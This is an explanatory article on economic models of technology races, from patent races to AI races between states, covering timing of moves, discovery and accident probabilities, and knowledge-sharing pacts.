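# Timing and information-sharing decisions in models of technology races

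## What does a model of a technology race contain?

A technology race is a contest in which rivals spend money on research because whoever makes a discovery first gains more than those who make it later. The rivals may be firms that want a patent or states that want a weapon. Economists developed the standard mathematical models of such races around 1980 to study whether competition between firms speeds up invention or merely wastes money on it. Later researchers adapted the models to governments competing over technologies whose accidents could hurt everyone, such as artificial intelligence.

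*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) points out that technology races resemble athletic ones. The largest prize, perhaps the only one, goes to whoever finishes first, and in anything longer than a sprint, competitors change tactics as they pull ahead or fall behind. The earliest models include the prize, but no competitor in them can pull ahead or fall behind. Much of the later work adds that possibility.

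### The parts

Most models have two players, though some early ones allow any number of identical firms. The winner may get a patent worth a fixed sum and the loser nothing, or the loser may also get something, such as the profit from imitating the winner. Research costs money, and it matters a good deal whether players pay the full cost at the start or spread it over the course of the race. Higher spending usually makes an early discovery more likely but does not guarantee it.

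A model can treat time as continuous or divide it into periods, with every player getting to move in each period. In both cases, players value a payoff less the later it arrives. In models with periods, the discount factor δ is the weight a player puts on a payoff one period later, relative to the same payoff now. If δ = 0.9, a gain of 100 next period is worth 90 now.

A model also contains knowledge, which is whatever a player has learned short of winning. A player's knowledge stock, A, is the number of units of knowledge it holds at the start of a period. The player with more is the leader, and the one with less is the laggard. Information, by contrast, is what each player can see of the other's position. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms know at once when a rival has made progress. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983)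 also includes a version in which the news arrives late, so a laggard can catch up before the leader can respond.

A player's expected payoff is the prize times the chance of winning it, minus expected spending, minus any harm the race does to that player.

### The memoryless patent race

In the simplest case, from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several firms compete to make the same discovery. The first to make it takes the prize, and the rest get nothing. Each firm's spending determines its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that the discovery has not yet been made. With a hazard rate of 2 a year, a firm has a chance of about 2 in 365, or just over 0.5%, on any one day, and would wait half a year on average if it worked alone.

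If two firms have constant hazard rates x and y, their chances of making the discovery in any very short interval are in the proportion x to y, and the chance that both make it is negligible. So if one of them succeeds in that interval, it is the firm with rate x with probability x/(x+y). This is true at every moment, so it is also that firm's probability of winning the race. The discovery arrives at the combined rate x+y, so the expected wait is 1/(x+y).

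With rates of 2 and 1 a year, the faster firm wins two times in three, and the expected wait for the first success is a third of a year, or four months. Working alone, the faster firm would take six months on average and the slower firm twelve. The actual wait varies widely. The chance that neither firm has succeeded by time t is e^(−(x+y)t), which is 37 percent after four months and 5 percent after a year.

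If four months pass with no discovery, the faster firm's chance of winning is still two in three, and the expected remaining wait is still four months. Economists call the model memoryless because nothing either firm has done so far affects these odds or the wait. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the competition looks the same at each point in time until somebody wins, so a firm has no reason to change its spending.

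In Loury's model, each firm makes a single payment at the start. He found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the first discovery still comes sooner because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending. He also found that firms spend more than a planner would want, since no firm considers how much its own speed reduces the others' chances.

In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms spend continuously until one of them wins. This small change in how firms pay reverses Loury's result, so each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

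An invented example shows why. Let the prize be $9 million, let the faster firm spend $3 million a year, and ignore discounting. The firm wins two times in three, which is worth $6 million, and expects to pay for four months of research, which costs $1 million. Its place in the race is therefore worth $5 million, and a discovery today, worth $9 million, would gain it $4 million. Now let a third firm join with a hazard rate of 1 a year. At unchanged speed the faster firm wins only half the time and expects to pay for three months, so its place in the race is worth $3.75 million, and a discovery today would gain it $5.25 million. Because its position is worse, it has more to gain from hurrying. In Loury's version, a firm spends the same amount whatever happens, and among equal firms each new rival reduces how much a little extra speed adds to the chance of winning.

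*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) computes an example with two identical firms and an expected race of three years. When only the winner gets a prize, each firm's research effort is 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would be best for the pair, and the excess destroys about 12 percent of what the race could have been worth to them. The firms do too much research because each fears preemption, which means losing the reward because a rival acts first. When the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, the firms do too little research (0.073 against a best level of 0.129), because each would rather wait for the other to do the work. Overspending therefore depends on how the model divides the prize and is not a general law of races.

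### What the memoryless race leaves out

Past research gives a firm no advantage in this model, and economists criticized this early on. Fudenberg and colleagues argued that the model does not describe a race, because no firm can pull ahead. Grossman and Shapiro objected that it has "no notion of progress or leadership". The omission matters because real competitors react to each other's position. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. To represent such a reaction, a model needs knowledge stocks that grow with research, or at least some stages between the start and the finish.

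In the memoryless race, a firm also has nothing to share before the end, because the only result is the discovery that ends the race. The model therefore cannot be used to study whether a leader should publish, license or hide what it has found. Grossman and Shapiro added one intermediate result, which is worth nothing in itself but which a firm must have before it can begin the final stage. A leader that holds this result can license it to the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, July 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, goes further and lets the leader hand over any number of units of its extra knowledge at the end of each period. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states that have given up nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear technology.

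Finally, a firm that loses a memoryless race loses only the money it has spent. This assumption is reasonable for many patents but poor for weapons. In the earlier example of two firms with rates of 2 and 1, suppose the slower firm spends $1.5 million a year. It wins a third of the time and expects to pay for four months of research, so its expected payoff is $3 million minus $0.5 million, or $2.5 million. If losing also does it $9 million of harm, its expected payoff falls to minus $3.5 million, because it loses two times in three. It would then be better off if nobody raced. But if it alone stays out, its rival wins for certain and it loses the full $9 million, so it races anyway. Stafford and Trager include this kind of harm in their model as κ, the amount by which the loser's payoff is reduced in every period after the winning breakthrough. They also include failures, accidents or other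 harms caused by new technology, each of which reduces both players' payoffs by λ, whichever of them was responsible.

### What counts as a solution

A modeller predicts what the players will do by looking for an equilibrium. The basic kind is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own plan. In the Nash equilibrium of Lee and Wilde's race, each firm's spending is the best reply to the spending of the others. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players as a group, and Doraszelski's two firms were in one when they overspent.

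A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. For example, a laggard might vow to keep researching whatever happens, in a market where two active firms would both lose money. If the leader believes the vow, its best reply is to quit, but if the leader stayed, the laggard would do better to quit. Subgame perfection, which Fudenberg and colleagues credit to Selten (1965), excludes such equilibria by requiring each player's plan to be the best available from every point the race could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The usual way to find a subgame perfect equilibrium is to work backwards. Grossman and Shapiro first solved for the spending of two firms that both have the intermediate result, then for a leader and a laggard, and only then for the start of the race. In the memoryless race, requiring subgame perfection makes no difference,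 because past spending does not affect the firms' future chances of success.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the present state of the race. A firm that holds three units of knowledge against a rival's two spends the same amount whether it has led from the start or has just overtaken its rival. This restriction keeps the mathematics manageable, but it prevents players from punishing a rival for breaking a promise. Stafford and Trager objected to Markov perfect equilibrium for this reason, since they wanted to study agreements that the players themselves enforce.

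The model uses a grim trigger, a plan to cooperate until the first breach and then punish forever. While they cooperate, the laggard stops researching and the leader passes on older discoveries. If the laggard does any research, or if the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, both permanently return to the strategies they would follow without an agreement.

Whether such a threat works depends on the players' patience, measured by the discount factor δ. Suppose restraint is worth 3 per period to each side, a breach brings 5 once, and racing brings 1 per period afterwards. Restraint is then the better choice if 3/(1−δ) is at least 5 + δ/(1−δ), which holds when δ is at least one half. The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment, so racing must itself be an equilibrium. The threat weakens as the race nears its end, because less time remains for punishment.

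### From patents to states

Models of patent races soon moved beyond a single step. By 1983 Fudenberg and colleagues had divided research into stages, so that a firm with less experience could reach the next stage first and become the favourite. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied two players racing to a finishing line and found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), research is uncertain and rivalry matters throughout the race. The leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Doraszelski's 2003 model replaced the stages with a stock of knowledge that grows with research and can decay.

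All of these are races between firms in which the worst outcome is a wasted research budget. Work on artificial intelligence introduced shared danger. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on safety precautions, and solved for the Nash equilibrium. Stafford and Trager classed that model as static, with a known endpoint, so it cannot show how cooperation might last or collapse over time. They wrote that they knew of no earlier model, in any discipline, that combined random progress, growing stocks of knowledge, choices throughout the race and accidents that hurt everyone.

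Later models vary the danger and the players' choices. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) have states trade safety against performance with incomplete information about each other's capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines a catastrophe that would affect everyone with a prize that only the winner receives. Under some conditions, its players deploy early even though the risk-adjusted expected result is a loss. Some models also include pausing as an explicit option. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and halting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously set their speed, from a full stop to a maximum, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the leader pauses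 until safety or its rival has caught up. Under other conditions, the only outcome is that both firms race at full speed forever.

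## In what order do the players move, and why does the order matter?

In the pact that Stafford and Trager studied, the laggard stops researching and the leader shares older discoveries with it. Neither side can sue the other for breaking the pact, so each relies on being able to respond to a violation. The order of moves affects how soon a player can respond and what it knows by then.

### One period of the race

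Every period in Stafford and Trager's model has the same steps:

1. Both players choose whether to research, which costs 1 per period.
2. Both learn who made a discovery, worth one unit of knowledge, and who caused a failure.
3. Both learn whether anyone has reached the breakthrough threshold, the stock of knowledge that wins the race. Nobody knows beforehand where it lies.
4. If one player now has more knowledge than the other, it chooses a transfer, T, of anything from nothing to the whole gap.
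5. The next period starts with the new stocks. If someone has reached the threshold, nobody moves again.

Suppose the leader starts a period with 7 units and the laggard with 5. Only the leader researches, and it makes a discovery that does not reach the threshold. It now has 8 units and can share up to 3 with the laggard. Under the pact it shares one, so the next period starts at 8 and 6, with the gap still at 2. Income in each period depends on the stocks at its start, so the discovery and the transfer both begin to affect income in the next period.

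The paper seems to have no later version with different rules. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Stafford worked, still dates it to July 2022 on its publications page *International institutions and agreements*.

### Who can respond, and when

If the laggard breaks the pact by researching, the leader finds out in step 2 and can withhold the transfer in step 4 of the same period. The laggard therefore cannot receive a transfer and seek its own discovery in the same period. Both players have the same probability of a discovery, ν, when they research. Cheating thus replaces an expected ν units that the laggard would have received for free with an expected ν units from its own research, which costs 1 and risks a failure, so its only gain is a chance to catch up.

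This quick punishment also requires the leader to see research as it happens. In a variant where the laggard can research in secret, the leader notices only if the laggard causes a failure or openly uses what it has found. Until then, a cheating laggard keeps receiving transfers.

The leader already knows whether it has won when it chooses the transfer. A unit that only the leader holds brings it α per period, while a shared unit brings each player α/2. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, α is 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.95. Sharing a unit then lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a loss worth 8.55 today, or more than eight periods' research costs. The leader accepts this loss during the race because withholding would end the pact. After the breakthrough, the laggard can no longer punish the leader, so the leader shares nothing.

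The pact allows for this, and the laggard loses little by it. In the same example, each discovery reaches the threshold with probability θ = 0.1, so the leader makes ten discoveries on average, including the winning one, and passes on a unit after each of the other nine.

The laggard's position within a period is weaker because it has already spent the period without researching by the time the leader decides what to share. In the example, where ν is 0.4, it has given up a 40 percent chance of a discovery. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the laggard can resume research only in the next period, one unit further behind.

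### Putting the transfer first

If each period began with the transfer instead, the players would still cycle through research, news and transfer, because nothing happens between the end of one period and the start of the next. A laggard that cheated would still miss the next transfer. The difference would come at the beginning of the game, if the leader had to hand over a unit before the laggard had held back from anything.

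That opening gift can decide whether a pact is possible. In the example above, where the loser of the race loses 4 per period and the winner gains 1, both players keep to the pact when the gap is 2. At a gap of 1 the laggard would rather race, and at 3 or more the leader would. If a leader two units ahead first gives the laggard one unit, the gap falls to 1 and the laggard races instead of keeping to the pact.

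A leader that starts three units ahead is willing to make the opening gift. It can either give one unit and continue at a gap of 2, or race from a gap of 3. Under the original order, a leader in a pact with a gap of 2 faces the same choice after each discovery, and it prefers to give. So with an opening gift, the only starting gap at which a pact can work is 3 instead of 2.

The leader would do worse if it chose the transfer before learning the current period's news, because it could then give a unit to a laggard that was already cheating, or give one away in the period in which it won.

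Stafford and Trager raise a similar problem with payments. If the leader pays a lump sum in advance, the laggard can take it and keep researching unless some authority enforces the contract.

*Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) studies a race between firms in which such an authority exists and the transfer comes first. A project has several steps, and a firm must finish each before starting the next. When one firm is ahead, it offers the laggard a licence at a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the laggard accepts, it pays the fee and receives one step of research. Each firm that has not finished the project then decides whether to keep investing.

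The leader can safely share first here because it is selling its knowledge for cash. It collects the fee before the laggard makes its next research decision, and it does not ask the laggard for restraint in return. Courts can see whether each firm has succeeded and can enforce the licence, but rival states have no court that can do this for them.

### Periods or continuous time

Two discoveries almost never coincide in Erkal and Minehart's model, where firms move in continuous time, but they often do in a model with periods. When two players with equal stocks both research and ν is 0.4, the chance that both make a discovery in a given period is 16 percent, and the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. A quarter of the periods with any discovery therefore have two. If the periods were much shorter and ν were 0.04, the share would be about 2 percent.

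Stafford and Trager give each player a 50 percent chance of winning if both reach the threshold in the same period. This rule has little effect on the results. Nobody gains more than one unit of research in a period, so only players who started the period with equal research can reach the threshold together, and their chances were equal anyway.

The delay before a player can react matters more than the order of moves. Fudenberg and colleagues studied a race with late news, divided into periods, in which a laggard can overtake only because of the lag in the news. As the lag shrinks towards zero, the leader can answer any burst of effort almost immediately, so the laggard loses its chance to overtake. In the limit, even a tiny head start makes the laggard drop out. A modeller who picks a period of a year instead of a month is therefore also assuming that a burst of effort can go unanswered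 for longer. In the pact, the length of a period likewise determines how much research time the laggard can lose before it responds to a breach.

Models also differ on whether a player that stops can start again. Erkal and Minehart treat a decision to stop investing as final. Fudenberg and colleagues do the same in their continuous-time model, to rule out cooperation that depends on threats about future behaviour. Stafford and Trager could not make that assumption, because in their model the laggard's only threat against the leader is to start researching again.

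### Fixing effort at the start or revising it

In Loury's patent race, each firm makes its whole investment at the start. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms adjust their effort throughout the race in response to the date and to how much each firm has learned. The firms in this model are identical, keep their findings private, and give up if nobody has succeeded by a fixed end date. *Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum, 1981) covers the case in which findings are available to everyone.

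Firms in Reinganum's model can revise their effort during the race, but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date, not on each other's progress, because the race, like Loury's, is memoryless. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that it makes no difference in this model whether firms commit to a schedule at the start or revise it as they go. Reinganum warned that the result would not carry over to other assumptions about discovery.

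Effort does rise over time, though. Doraszelski traced this to two features of her model, and her formula makes it possible to separate them.

An end date makes firms work harder as it approaches. In a race between two firms with a winner-take-all prize and no discounting, staying in the race long before the end date is worth a third of the prize to each firm, so a discovery would gain it the other two thirds. Just before the end date, staying in is worth almost nothing, so a discovery would gain the firm nearly the whole prize. Each firm's effort is proportional to this gain, so it rises by half over the race.

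The other is uneven discounting. Reinganum fixed the prize's present value, so it is the same whether a firm wins next year or in twenty years, but she discounted the cost of research. Delay therefore makes research cheaper relative to the prize. With no end date and an interest rate of 5 percent, effort would grow by about 5 percent a year and double roughly every 14 years.

Doraszelski discounted the prize as well as the costs and removed the end date. Effort then stayed constant, as in Lee and Wilde's race. The increase in effort in Reinganum's model therefore comes from how she modeled time and is not evidence that rivals speed up as a race goes on.

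Being able to revise a plan matters once past research affects a firm's current chance of success. In Doraszelski's model, past research adds to a firm's knowledge stock, and firms change their effort as these stocks change. If such a race has room for only one firm, commitment can even reverse which firm stays in. The laggard's threat to keep researching is not credible if it can reconsider, but could drive out the leader if it were binding.

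### Investing at once or in turn

Stafford and Trager's players choose their research in each period without seeing the other's choice for that period. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, studied contests in which some players see others' investments before choosing their own. Each player invests once, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total investment. The same model describes a patent race between very patient firms if each firm makes one payment at the start and its hazard rate is proportional to that payment.

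With two identical players, the order makes no difference. Suppose the prize is 100. If they choose at the same time, each invests 25, and together they spend half the prize. If one goes first, it gains nothing by investing slightly more than 25 to discourage the other, because the other's best reply stays the same. Both still invest 25.

With three players the order does matter. A later player now invests less when it sees that those before it have invested more, which gives the early players a reason to invest heavily. The later players cut back by less than the early players add, so total spending rises from 66.7 to 78.9. Solving Hinnosaar's equations for each player gives these figures:

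| Player | Investment | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First to invest | 35.9 | 46% | 9.6 |
| Second to invest | 26.3 | 33% | 7.0 |
| Third to invest | 16.7 | 21% | 4.5 |
| Each player, if all invest at once | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 |

Going first is better than going second or third, but even the first player would earn more if all three invested at once.

The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Five players who invest in turn together spend about 96 percent of the prize's value, as much as 24 players who invest simultaneously. The players would rather spend less, but if the extra investment goes into research, a public that wants the discovery soon may not consider it waste.

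These results do not carry over directly to Stafford and Trager's race, where the two players choose whether to research and meet again in the next period. Hinnosaar argued that letting identical players add to their investments at the end would probably change little, because each would still want its rivals to see its investment early. But he cites work by Leininger and Yang (1994) in which unlimited chances to react allow the players to collude.

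## How do the models represent discovery and failure?

After the players choose whether to research, chance determines what they find and whether anyone gets hurt. Writers on technology races use "failure" to mean three different things. Research can find nothing in one period and succeed in the next. A project can be impossible, however much research the players do. And a new technology can cause an accident or other harm, even in a period when the research goes well. Stafford and Trager use "failure" only for this kind of harm.

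In Loury's patent race, research can be fruitless for a time, but the discovery is certain to come eventually and harms nobody. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, and Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, add the possibility that a project is impossible, but they don't include accidents. Stafford and Trager include both fruitless research and accidents, but a breakthrough is always there to be found by a player that keeps going. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, leave out bad luck in research. A firm's technology advances steadily while the firm works on it, and the uncertainty is about when disaster will strike. The same is true of their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. None of these models combines fruitless research, impossible projects and accidents.

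### Discovery and the end of the race

In each period of Stafford and Trager's race, a player that researches has a chance ν of making a discovery and a chance φ of causing a failure. It can do both in the same period, and one player's failure does not make the other's more likely. If ν is 0.4, as before, φ is 0.05, and a player's discoveries and failures are independent, a period of research brings a discovery without a failure 38 percent of the time, both 2 percent of the time, a failure alone 3 percent, and neither 57 percent.

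In Stafford and Trager's model, each discovery beyond the leader's stock has the same chance, θ, of being the breakthrough, however many have already fallen short. If θ is 0.1, the players believe there is a 10 percent chance that the breakthrough threshold lies at the next unit, a 9 percent chance that it lies at the one after that, then 8.1 percent, and so on. Stafford and Trager chose this geometric distribution because the constant chance keeps the model tractable.

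With a clear leader, the race ends in a given period only if the leader makes a discovery and that discovery is the breakthrough. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the race lasts 25 periods on average. Half of such races end within 17 periods, but about one in eight lasts more than 50.

If the players are tied and both research, the chance that at least one makes a discovery rises to 64 percent. If both do, they reach the same new stock, so the chance of a breakthrough is still 10 percent. The chance that the race ends is therefore 6.4 percent.

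The laggard's research adds nothing to the 0.04, because the leader has already reached every stock up to its current one without finding the breakthrough. Suppose the leader holds 7 units and the laggard 5. The laggard's sixth and seventh units cannot win the race, since the leader already has them and has not won. The laggard can make a discovery that might end the race only after it catches up with the leader.

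A laggard can still win, though. If both players research in every period, there is a 24 percent chance that only the leader makes a discovery and a 24 percent chance that only the laggard does, so the gap is as likely to shrink as to grow. The laggard's difficulty is that the leader may reach the threshold while it is catching up. These rules imply the following chances:

| Units behind | Laggard's chance of winning |
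|---:|---:|
| 0 (tied) | 50% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 1% |

Each one-unit increase in the gap cuts the laggard's chance by a little under a third. A lower θ would make this cut smaller, because the laggard would have more time to catch up.

### What an accident costs, and who causes it

A failure costs both players λ, so one player's research costs each of them an expected λφ per period in accidents. This is 0.25 in Stafford and Trager's example, so each player bears 0.5 per period when both research and 0.25 when only one does. A laggard that stops researching saves itself 1.25 per period (the research cost of 1 plus 0.25 in expected accident costs) and saves the leader 0.25. Over 25 periods, the leader saves 6.25 before discounting, more than six periods' research costs.

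A self-interested laggard ignores this benefit to the leader, which economists call an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of such a hazard externality from those of discounting and the contest for the prize.

In the main version of Stafford and Trager's model, the probability of an accident, φ, and its cost, λ, matter only through their product, λφ. A failure changes nobody's knowledge or options, so a one-in-four chance of an accident that costs 1 is equivalent to a one-in-400 chance of an accident that costs 100. This equivalence does not hold in their variant with secret research, where an accident can expose a cheating laggard. The chance that a laggard researches for ten periods without an accident is about 6 percent if φ is 0.25 and about 98 percent if φ is 0.0025. Cheating is therefore much harder to detect when accidents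 are rare and severe than when they are frequent and mild, even if the expected damage is the same.

A disaster that ends everything affects incentives differently from a bearable loss. In the example, a 0.25 percent chance of losing a future worth 100 is an expected loss of 0.25. If the player's technology improves until that future is worth 200, the expected loss rises to 0.5, while Stafford and Trager's λφ does not change. Players who could lose everything therefore have more reason for caution as their technology becomes more valuable.

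Fudenberg and Koh also differ on who creates the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster strikes as if the technology had crossed an unknown threshold, and only the more advanced firm can cross it. A laggard that catches up adds no risk, because the leader has already reached the same level safely. Stafford and Trager instead assume that a laggard's own research carries the full φ even when it repeats what the leader has done. In their model, the laggard avoids this risk only if the leader shares its knowledge, along with what it has learned about using it safely. Much of the safety benefit of their pact depends on this assumption. If catching up were harmless, persuading the laggard to stop would still save research costs, but it would prevent no accidents until the laggard drew level.

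In both of these models, a player that stops researching creates no further danger. If the danger comes from using a technology instead of developing it, it can continue after research stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes no risk below a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed. Above the threshold, the hazard depends on how far the most advanced firm's capability exceeds it. If the leader is two units above the threshold and safety advances by half a unit a year, a pause leaves both firms exposed for four more years, though the danger shrinks as safety catches up.

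In other models, players can influence the chance of harm. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each country's policy has a safety level, and a winner avoids catastrophe with a probability equal to that level. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, so a country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, safety knowledge instead improves at a fixed rate, whatever the players do. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when states can trade safety for performance, races are usually more dangerous if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Stafford and Trager's players can reduce accidents only by doing less research.

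### Learning whether a project is possible

The players in Stafford and Trager's model know ν, φ and θ from the start. Real researchers may not know whether their goal is achievable, and a long run without success is evidence that it isn't.

Suppose two firms each succeed at a hazard rate of h if a project is possible, and never succeed if it is not. They announce any success immediately, and both begin with a belief p that the project is possible. If it is possible, the chance that neither has succeeded by time t is e^(−2ht). If it is impossible, silence is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives their belief after time t without news:

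p·e^(−2ht) / (p·e^(−2ht) + 1 − p)

Song and Zhao use this formula for the part of their race in which firms disclose every success. Suppose there are 100 such projects, of which 50 are possible, with p = 0.5 and h = 1 a year. After six months, firms have solved about 32 of the possible projects, leaving 18 possible and 50 impossible ones. A firm still waiting therefore believes there is an 18/68 chance, or about 0.27, that its project is possible. After a year, only about 7 possible projects remain unsolved, and this probability falls to 0.12.

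The exponent contains a 2 because each firm learns from its rival's silence as well as from its own lack of results. A firm working alone would take a year to become as pessimistic as two firms become in six months.

A rival's silence is less informative if the rival might be hiding a success. In the equilibrium of Song and Zhao's two-stage race, firms disclose an early solution to the first stage but withhold a later one. Suppose the firms in the example stop disclosing after six months, and a firm with a solution finishes the second stage at a rate of 0.5 a year. After a year without news, a firm that has not succeeded itself holds a belief of about 0.18 instead of 0.12, because its rival may have solved the first stage and be quietly working on the second.

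Failures also lower belief faster when a workable project is more likely to succeed on each trial. Dosis and Muthoo compare two cases, both starting from a 90 percent belief that the project can work. If each trial of a workable project succeeds one time in ten, 21 failed trials lower the belief to about 50 percent. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the same 21 failures lower it only to 88 percent, because most trials would fail even if the project could work.

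This learning removes the memoryless property of the basic patent race. The underlying hazard rate h never changes, but a firm's expected rate, h times its belief, falls in the example from 0.5 a year at the start to 0.12 a year after one year. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) found that firms cut their spending as their expected rate falls, and may leave the race.

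If both firms' projects are possible or impossible together, a rival's success immediately raises a firm's belief that its own project is possible to 1. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that this news is bad for the firm because it has fallen behind, but good because it has learned that the problem may be easier than it feared. Dosis and Muthoo give the example of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that did this at 35 kelvin, which had seemed impossible. Others soon reached about 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists joined the race.

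Players can learn about danger in the same way, except that a period without failures is good news. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) studied users of a new technology who do not know how often it will fail. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in passenger jets. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

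In the simplest case, a good technology never breaks down, so one breakdown proves the technology is bad. Suppose two users each begin with a 50 percent belief that a technology is good, and a bad one breaks down once a year on average for each of them. After six months without a breakdown, their belief rises to 73 percent, and after a year to 88 percent. If a good technology also breaks down, but half as often as a bad one, a single breakdown lowers a 50 percent belief only to 33 percent. The users in this model see each other's breakdowns, but rivals in a real race might prefer to hide theirs.

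### What constant, independent chances leave out

The players in Stafford and Trager's model already know every probability, so no run of results changes their estimates. With θ = 0.1, a leader has about a 4 percent chance of making thirty discoveries without a breakthrough. A real leader might by then suspect that the goal was further off than it had thought, or did not exist, but the leader in the model still expects to need only ten more discoveries.

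These numbers would change a good deal if the players doubted that a breakthrough existed. Suppose they thought there was a 50 percent chance of one, with θ = 0.1 if it did exist. The next discovery would then have a 5 percent chance of winning the race at the start, 2.6 percent after ten discoveries and 1.1 percent after twenty. The players would fear losing less as the race went on, so the leader would have less reason to share knowledge to keep the laggard out.

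Because ν is constant, the laggard also gains nothing from knowing that a discovery is possible. Its chance of finding something the leader found years ago is 40 percent per period, the same as the leader's chance of finding something new. If the laggard's chance were 60 percent while it was retracing the leader's steps, the gap would shrink by one unit every five periods on average. Stafford and Trager suggest that later work study learning from a rival's progress. In their model, research results also arrive in the same period a player pays for the research, whereas real research often takes longer.

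The assumption of a single line of research also matters. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes a search among infinitely many different projects, where growing doubt about one makes the searcher more hopeful about untried ones. In a smaller example, if exactly one of four equally promising methods works, ruling out the first raises each remaining method's chance from 25 to 33 percent. The search in this model never ends, whereas a searcher with only one project eventually stops after repeated disappointment.

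Finally, rivals that use similar methods may have accidents for the same reason. If φ is 0.05 and accidents are independent, both players have one in the same period only once in 400 periods. If every accident came from a shared flaw, this would happen once in 20 periods. Each player's expected loss would still be 2λφ per period, so the difference wouldn't matter to Stafford and Trager's players, who care only about the total. It would matter if two accidents at once did more than twice the damage of one, for example because neither country could help the other.

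## How is each side's stock of knowledge updated?

In Stafford and Trager's model, each player's stock for the next period is a simple sum:

- leader's next stock = leader's present stock + leader's discovery
- laggard's next stock = laggard's present stock + laggard's discovery + transfer T

A discovery counts as 1 and its absence as 0. A transfer can bring the laggard level with the leader but never put it ahead. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the next gap:

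next gap = G + leader's discovery − laggard's discovery − T

Without a transfer, the gap changes by at most one unit per period. A laggard one unit behind can catch up in one period but needs at least two to take the lead. Under the pact, the laggard makes no discoveries and T equals the leader's discovery, so the last three terms sum to zero and the gap never changes.

Suppose the leader starts with 5 units and the laggard with 3. The leader makes discoveries in periods 1, 3 and 4. The laggard makes discoveries in periods 2 and 3 if it researches. None of these is the breakthrough. The table shows the stocks after each period, with the leader's stock listed first. In the last column, the laggard is idle, as in the pact, but the leader shares everything it has.

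| Period | Leader's discovery | Laggard's discovery if it researches | Race without sharing | Pact | Full sharing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | – | – | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (6, 3) | (6, 4) | (6, 6) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 6) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (7, 5) | (7, 5) | (7, 7) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (8, 5) | (8, 6) | (8, 8) |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | (8, 5) | (8, 6) | (8, 8) |

In the race, the laggard spends five periods finding its fourth and fifth units, which the leader already had. Under the pact, it receives its fourth, fifth and sixth units from the leader without doing any research. The extra unit is due to chance, since a laggard gains an average of ν units per period in both cases, from its own research in the race and from what the leader shares in the pact.

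### Who gains from sharing

With a benefit per unit, α, of 0.9 per period, split equally when both players hold the unit, the final stocks in the table bring these benefits:

| Case | Final stocks | Leader's benefit per period | Laggard's benefit per period | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race without sharing | (8, 5) | 4.95 | 2.25 | 7.2 |
| Pact | (8, 6) | 4.50 | 2.70 | 7.2 |
| Full sharing | (8, 8) | 3.60 | 3.60 | 7.2 |

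The total is always α times the leader's stock, so sharing only moves benefit from the leader to the laggard.

The players gain jointly from the pact because the laggard stops researching. Over the five periods, they earn a combined 28.8 in all three cases. In the race, they also spend 10 on research and expect to lose 5 to accidents, taking λφ as 0.25. When the laggard is idle, these costs fall to 5 and 2.5, which leaves the pair with 21.3 instead of 13.8.

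The laggard gets most of this gain. Its net payoff over the five periods rises from 1.5 in the race to 8.65 in the pact, while the leader's rises only from 12.3 to 12.65. With full sharing the leader would get 9.05, less than in the race. These sums leave out discounting, income after the fifth period and the stakes of the breakthrough, all of which affect whether a leader would agree to share.

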